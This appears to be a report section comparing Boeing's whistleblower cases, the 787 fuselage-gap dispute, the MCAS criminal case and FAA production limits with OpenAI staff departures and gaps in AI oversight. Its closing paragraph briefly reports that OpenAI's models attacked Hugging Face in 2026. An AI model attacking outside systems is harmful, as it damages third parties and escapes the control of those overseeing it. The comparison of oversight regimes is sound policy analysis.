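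Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, made his allegations public on 9 April 2024 and testified to a Senate subcommittee eight days later. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, heard testimony from former OpenAI employees that September.

Boeing builds the 787's fuselage from large carbon-composite sections. Workers push two sections together, fill any gap wider than five thousandths of an inch (about an eighth of a millimetre) with thin pieces called shims, and then pull the sections tight and fasten them. Salehpour said that workers had closed gaps with excessive force instead of filling them. He described "people jumping on pieces of the airplane" to reporters (Skift, 2024). He feared that the strain would eventually crack the material.

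Boeing had not hidden the gaps themselves. According to The Chronicle's *New Boeing whistleblower alleges serious structural flaws on 787 and 777 jets*, the company found them in 2020, halted most deliveries for almost two years at a projected cost of $6.3 billion, and resumed after the FAA approved its fix in August 2022. Salehpour made factual claims about how workers had closed the gaps, but his view of the danger to aircraft already flying was a disputed judgement.

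Two days before Salehpour testified, Boeing's engineers told a briefing that the 787's composite skin was nearly immune to the fatigue that weakens aluminium (Fortune, 2024). They had put a full-size 787 through 165,000 simulated flights, several times as many as one aircraft would make in service, and found no fatigue in the composite. The Chronicle's *Boeing says no 787 safety risk after whistleblower raises troubling claims* adds that nearly 1,000 aircraft then flying had the gaps, and that Boeing had seen no resulting problem. The test is strong evidence if the joints on the test aircraft were as bad as the worst ones Salehpour described.

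John Hart-Smith, a Boeing composites specialist, had told the company that building the 787 from giant one-piece barrels would be an expensive mistake, and managers sidelined him for it. The Daily Herald's *Ex-Boeing engineer sidelined after a 787 critique defends troubled plane* reports that he felt some kinship with Salehpour but disagreed with him and defended the aircraft.

The FAA has not publicly confirmed that the fuselage joints are unsafe. But in March 2026 it proposed mandatory inspections of a different joint, where the wings meet the body. FlightGlobal reports that large shim gaps and high pulling forces there could cause cracks around the fastener holes, and that existing inspections might miss them. The proposal covers only 17 American aircraft, and Boeing supports it. Salehpour was therefore right that forcing a gap closed could cause fatigue in a 787, but the FAA confirmed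 the problem in a different place and on far fewer aircraft than he alleged.

### The criminal case and the production limit

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, because two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility, and the department agreed to suspend the prosecution if the company reformed. On 14 May 2024, the day Ilya Sutskever announced he was leaving OpenAI, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate anti-fraud programme.

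Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because it gave the company a veto over the choice of independent monitor. In May 2025, the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid $1.1 billion and improved its compliance. This agreement dropped the monitor and let Boeing choose its own consultant.

O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025 because precedent gave him almost no power to refuse. In *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (2025), his order for the federal court in northern Texas, he wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability". He also called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", since Boeing had signed a confession. The victims' families appealed, and the Fifth Circuit ruled against them on 31 March 2026 in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). Chiem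 (2026) reports in *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* that two weeks later they asked the full appeals court to review the decision.

The FAA's limit on production put more immediate pressure on Boeing than its fines did. Fortune (2025) reports that the agency sought $3.1 million in fines over a series of alleged safety violations around the time of the panel accident. The House committee cites an estimate that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the proposed fines came to about a quarter of the profit on one aircraft. The limit put the profit on many aircraft at risk, although Boeing's factories were struggling to reach 38 a month for much of 2024 anyway.

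The agency raised the limit to 42 in October 2025 and to 47 in May 2026 (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026). In July it restored Boeing's authority to issue the final safety certificate for every new MAX and 787. The FAA (2026) explained that it and Boeing had taken turns issuing the certificates for eight months, and that it had found comparable production quality regardless of who issued them. In October it approved the MAX 10, the largest version, for passenger service.

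### Boeing and OpenAI in the spring of 2024

| | Boeing | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The FAA could ground aircraft and limit production | No agency had clear authority over the models |
| Things to inspect | Bolts, drilled holes, gaps between sections | Exit contracts; the models only on the company's terms |
| Victims' families | Relatives of 346 people, with a right to be heard in court | None for the danger the departing staff described |
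| Required records | Inspection and repair records for each aircraft | No federal rule requiring records of safety tests |
| Official response | Grounding in 1 day; production limit in 19; hearing 8 days after Salehpour spoke out | Senate hearing after four months |

Mandatory records may be the most useful of these advantages, because a missing or false record is clearly an offence in itself. In April 2024 a Boeing employee reported that workers might not have carried out required checks where the 787's wings join its body. Boeing told the FAA, which opened an investigation. FLYING's *FAA Launches Investigation Into Boeing 787 Production Line* reports that the agency was also examining whether staff had falsified the records. When Jan Leike complained that his team at OpenAI had lacked computing power, officials had no similar offence to investigate, because no law required OpenAI to provide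 computing power to the team or to record how much it received.

The victims' families kept public attention on the criminal case for years. A court ruled that relatives of those killed counted as crime victims and that prosecutors had violated their right to be consulted about the 2021 agreement. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law in Ethiopia, testified to the House committee. The catastrophe that OpenAI's former staff feared had not happened, so there were no bereaved relatives to testify about it.

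The difference in speed is partly misleading. Senators heard Salehpour within eight days because a panel had blown out of a Boeing aircraft three months earlier, whereas OpenAI's critics spoke before any comparable accident. Ewbank's resignation in 2015 is a fairer comparison, and the FAA did not ground the MAX until four years later. OpenAI also began to retreat from its exit terms within about a day of the first press report, without a regulator intervening, because the contracts were easy to check.

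### Whether having a regulator was enough

Sceptics can object that Boeing's insiders had a regulator and were still ignored until aircraft failed. The House committee's staff partly blamed the disaster on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing left MCAS unchanged. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the Ethiopian crash came three months later.

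The cases of Ewbank and Pierson are weaker evidence for the objection than they seem, because both men first took their concerns to Boeing's managers. The FAA could not act on a resignation or an e-mail it had not seen. Ewbank also said Boeing had hidden flaws in the older crew-alerting system from regulators.

The 787's battery is a better test. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the Senate committee that an FAA specialist had warned of an uncontrolled fire and proposed enclosing the battery in a steel box vented to the outside. FAA managers overruled the specialist and left the approval to Boeing. The FAA required a vented steel box only after battery fires grounded the fleet in 2013.

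But the FAA has also acted before anyone died. It halted 787 deliveries in 2021 over the gaps, three years before Salehpour spoke out. It also substantiated a 2014 complaint by Martin Bickeboeller, a Boeing engineer who had reported faulty parts from suppliers, and ordered Boeing to correct the problems. Years later, he told the Senate committee that the company still had not done so adequately.

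An agency like the FAA therefore cannot guarantee that anyone will heed an insider in time, but it can stop production as soon as it decides to. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in 2026, no federal agency had comparable power over them. Giving an agency that power would not be enough if the agency had only one engineer for every 60 company employees doing its work. O'Connor's complaint that Boeing chose its own consultant also applies to the White House's instruction that AI developers hire outside auditors, because a company that picks and pays its auditor can look for one that will not delay a release.
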